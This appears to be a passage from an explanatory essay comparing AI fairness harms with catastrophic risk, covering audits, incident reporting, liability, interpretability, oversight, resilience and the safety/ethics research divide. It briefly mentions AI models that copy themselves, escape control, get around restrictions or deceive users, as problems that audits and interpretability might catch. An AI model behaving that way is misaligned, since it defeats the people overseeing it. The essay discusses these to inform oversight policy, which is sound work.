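Weakened institutions could also make an AI catastrophe more likely without threatening humanity's survival, for example by turning a bad pandemic into one that kills hundreds of millions. Unfair AI might contribute to this in four steps:

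1. A government uses AI to make unfair decisions that people can't effectively contest.
2. The victims, and others who hear about them, lose trust in the government.
3. When a crisis comes, fewer people follow official advice.
4. The crisis kills more people than it otherwise would have.

The first step has already happened, most clearly in the Dutch benefits scandal. Part of the second has experimental support. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports a survey experiment in which participants read different descriptions of how governments use AI. Those who read that AI is hard to hold accountable, especially when it makes mistakes, agreed less that they could effectively challenge a state decision (0.90 points lower on the survey's scale). Those who read that AI's decisions lack transparency agreed more that the government is difficult to scrutinize (1.00 point higher). Both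 groups also had less trust in institutions.

These participants read about AI that was opaque or hard to contest, so the experiment didn't test unfairness itself. People may distrust even fair algorithms. *Do You Trust the Process?* (2025) cites research in which citizens considered algorithmic decision makers less competent, honest and benevolent than human ones. The effect on trust across a whole country is also uncertain. Robodebt wrongly billed fewer than 2 percent of Australians, so it could lower national trust only if many others lost trust after hearing about it.

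The third step is plausible, since vaccination and quarantine depend on public cooperation, but Kasirzadeh supports it with a thought experiment instead of data. The fourth step depends on the kind of crisis. Distrust of officials could lead to many deaths in a pandemic, but it would make little difference if an AI system launched nuclear missiles.

A rough calculation shows how much the missing numbers matter. Suppose a pandemic that would kill 300 million people has a 1 percent chance of happening over ten years. Suppose public distrust would add 10 percent to the death toll, and unfair AI causes 1 percent of the distrust. Unfair AI would then add 300,000 deaths to the pandemic, or 3,000 in expectation. At 40 years per death, that is 120,000 life-years, about 2 percent of the 5 million lost directly to unfair AI in the earlier worked example. But if distrust doubled the death toll and unfair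 AI caused 10 percent of the distrust, the expected indirect harm would be 12 million life-years, more than twice the direct harm. Until researchers have measured these effects, the case for making AI fair should rest mainly on the people it hurts directly.

### Remedies that help with both

Brauner and Chan want independent auditors to examine how laboratories develop AI. Audits have exposed bias in face recognition, and they could also catch a model that copies itself or escapes human control. Outsiders are useful because companies can misjudge their own products. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool that the health software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

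Auditors need different skills and data for each problem. To find bias, they need to know the age, sex or race of the people a system assessed and what happened to them, which often means waiting until the system is in use. To find out whether a model could help someone design a pathogen, they need to know biology, and they have to finish testing before the public can use the model.

Incident reporting rules would require companies and agencies to tell a regulator about serious failures. The regulator could then notice a fault that recurs in many places, whether it leads to false accusations or lets models get around their restrictions. But bias may be visible only across thousands of decisions, so detecting it also requires routine statistics. Reports help prevent a catastrophe only if smaller failures come first, and an engineered plague might happen without any.

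Liability gives companies a financial reason to prevent harm. It works better against unfair AI than against catastrophe, because the victims of unfair AI are alive to sue and companies can usually afford to pay them. If courts valued a life at $10 million, 100,000 deaths would bankrupt a company worth $1 trillion. Liability for 300 million deaths would deter that company no more than liability for 100,000, so the largest risks call for rules that apply before any harm occurs, such as licenses. But accountability, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, is primarily about justice for those whom AI has harmed, so compensating a Robodebt victim is worthwhile even if it deters nobody.

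Interpretability research, which studies how a model turns inputs into outputs, could reveal that a hiring model relies on a stand-in for race or that a more capable model is deceiving its users. Karvonen and Marks found bias in résumé screening and reduced it by editing the models' internal representations of race and sex. Someone who is refused a bank loan usually needs a simpler explanation, such as that another $2,000 of income would have been enough. The applicant can act on that or dispute it, but it wouldn't help an engineer detect deception.

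Human oversight could stop both a wrongful benefit cut and an unjustified missile launch. Brauner and Chan want it for all critical decisions, and would avoid uses as dangerous as lethal autonomous weapons. But the doctors who reviewed the health score left most of its bias in place, partly because a reviewer who sees one patient at a time can't easily see a pattern. Very capable systems may do work that is too complex for people to judge. Researchers are testing methods such as debate, in which a system defends its answer against a copy of itself and a person decides which one won. Debate might help people supervise a superintelligent system, but a caseworker who has no authority to overrule a score needs a change in the rules.

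Some of Brauner and Chan's proposals help mainly with one of the two harms. For example, they suggest that governments monitor the use of large amounts of computing power, which could reveal who is training the most capable models. This monitoring would not have detected Robodebt, because its formula needed so little computing power that it could have run on a laptop.

### Resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that making models safe is only one part of managing AI's risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become better at withstanding the harm such models could do. They call resilience "the most neglected component today" and have founded a research organization, STABL, partly to study how to improve it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) makes a similar case, noting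 that many existing approaches focus on how developers build dangerous abilities into AI and make them available.

Resilience can reduce both harms. Pandemic defenses help however a virus arose, as Benthall argued, and a working appeals office helps people whether software or an official made the mistake. But a ministry has to decide how much to spend on masks and how much on appeals, so it still has to weigh one harm against the other. Kapoor and colleagues' announcement sets out a research program but doesn't compare what those measures would achieve.

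### How far apart the researchers are

Few researchers work on the two problems together, even though the problems may overlap. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety, all available by July 2025. They left out 19 papers whose full text was unavailable. An AI model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how much it discussed the other field's views and one for how far it combined ideas from both fields. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high.

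| Category | Discussion of the other field | Combination of ideas | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's approach outright (1.48 percent against 0.34 percent). Safety papers were more likely to try to connect the two fields (2.14 percent against 1.19 percent).

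Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers by topic and found that both fields study unreliable benchmarks, opaque models, weak regulation, misuse and ways to teach AI human values. But the 59 bridging papers concentrate on values and rules. None of them dealt with making systems robust against attacks, compared with 20 percent of disengaged papers. Only six papers across the three smaller categories considered what happens when many AI systems fail together. That is a promising problem for both fields, because a shared flaw could make many employers reject the same applicants or make many AI agents fail at once.

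The scores are somewhat uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, they agreed with the model only moderately at first, and more after reading its explanations. "Disengagement" can also sound worse than it is, since a paper on a narrow technical question may have no reason to discuss another field.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) found a similar divide in who works with whom. The study analyzed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and classified authors by the keywords in their papers. About 83 percent of collaborations were between authors in the same category, and 5 percent of papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between safety and ethics. But 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields, so many researchers may already know something about both.

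Harding and Kirk-Giannini would end the division by defining AI safety as all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Laboratories would no longer have separate ethics and safety teams, and funders would judge every project by how much harm it could prevent. Some people might worry that work on catastrophe would then get less priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that this work would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it prevented more harm, though they suspect that it wouldn't.

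Harding and Kirk-Giannini's proposal is a sensible way to organize research, but funders would still have to estimate which project prevents more harm, and the two sides disagree about that. The proposal could also leave out part of what fairness researchers do, since Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that questions about legitimate power and justice for victims often have little to do with reducing harm.

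### When the remedies conflict

The most common conflict is over skilled people. Suppose a regulator has 20 auditors, who together can check either 40 hiring systems or four of the most capable AI models in a year. Training more auditors would eventually help with both problems, but this year, assigning more auditors to one leaves fewer for the other.

Measures against catastrophe, such as the mass surveillance that Bostrom considered, can also create the kind of harm that fairness researchers study. Kasirzadeh describes a cycle in which citizens resist surveillance, the government responds with more of it, and democratic institutions weaken. A measure against a decisive risk could add to an accumulative one. The two kinds of risk also call for different oversight. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI, similar to the control of nuclear weapons, and a network of separate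 bodies to watch for smaller harms in each sector. A government could have both if it kept the central authority from taking over the sector bodies' staff and powers.

It is harder to settle who should have access to models. Keeping a powerful model's inner workings secret makes it harder for criminals to remove its safeguards, but it also prevents outside researchers from examining the model for bias. The US government's June 2026 order against foreign access to two Anthropic models would have stopped foreign fairness researchers as well as spies. One compromise is to give approved researchers supervised access, though whoever approves them could exclude critics.

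Some technical safeguards interfere with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a mathematical proof that it is harder to build a system that both resists attacks and protects private data than one that does either alone. They also cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic speech can bias a model against marginalized groups. They want researchers to study such conflicts systematically and find out who bears the harm.

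### The choice that remains

A remedy that helps with both problems isn't always the best use of money. Suppose $10 million spent on auditors would save 40,000 life-years from unfair AI and, in expectation, 60,000 from catastrophe. That total of 100,000 is more than the same money would save through a fairness program (70,000) or a pandemic program (90,000). But if a better pandemic program would save 150,000, a government that wanted to save the most life-years should choose it, even though it does nothing for fairness.

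Shared remedies reduce the need to choose between the two harms more in lawmaking than in budgeting. A legislature can require AI companies to address both, just as airlines have to prevent both crashes and unfair treatment of passengers. It can make the companies accept outside audits, report failures and give people a way to appeal. But vaccines and tests for dangerous abilities do nothing for a rejected job applicant or someone charged a false debt. A foundation or ministry with a fixed budget will therefore still face most of the trade-off after funding the work that serves both aims.
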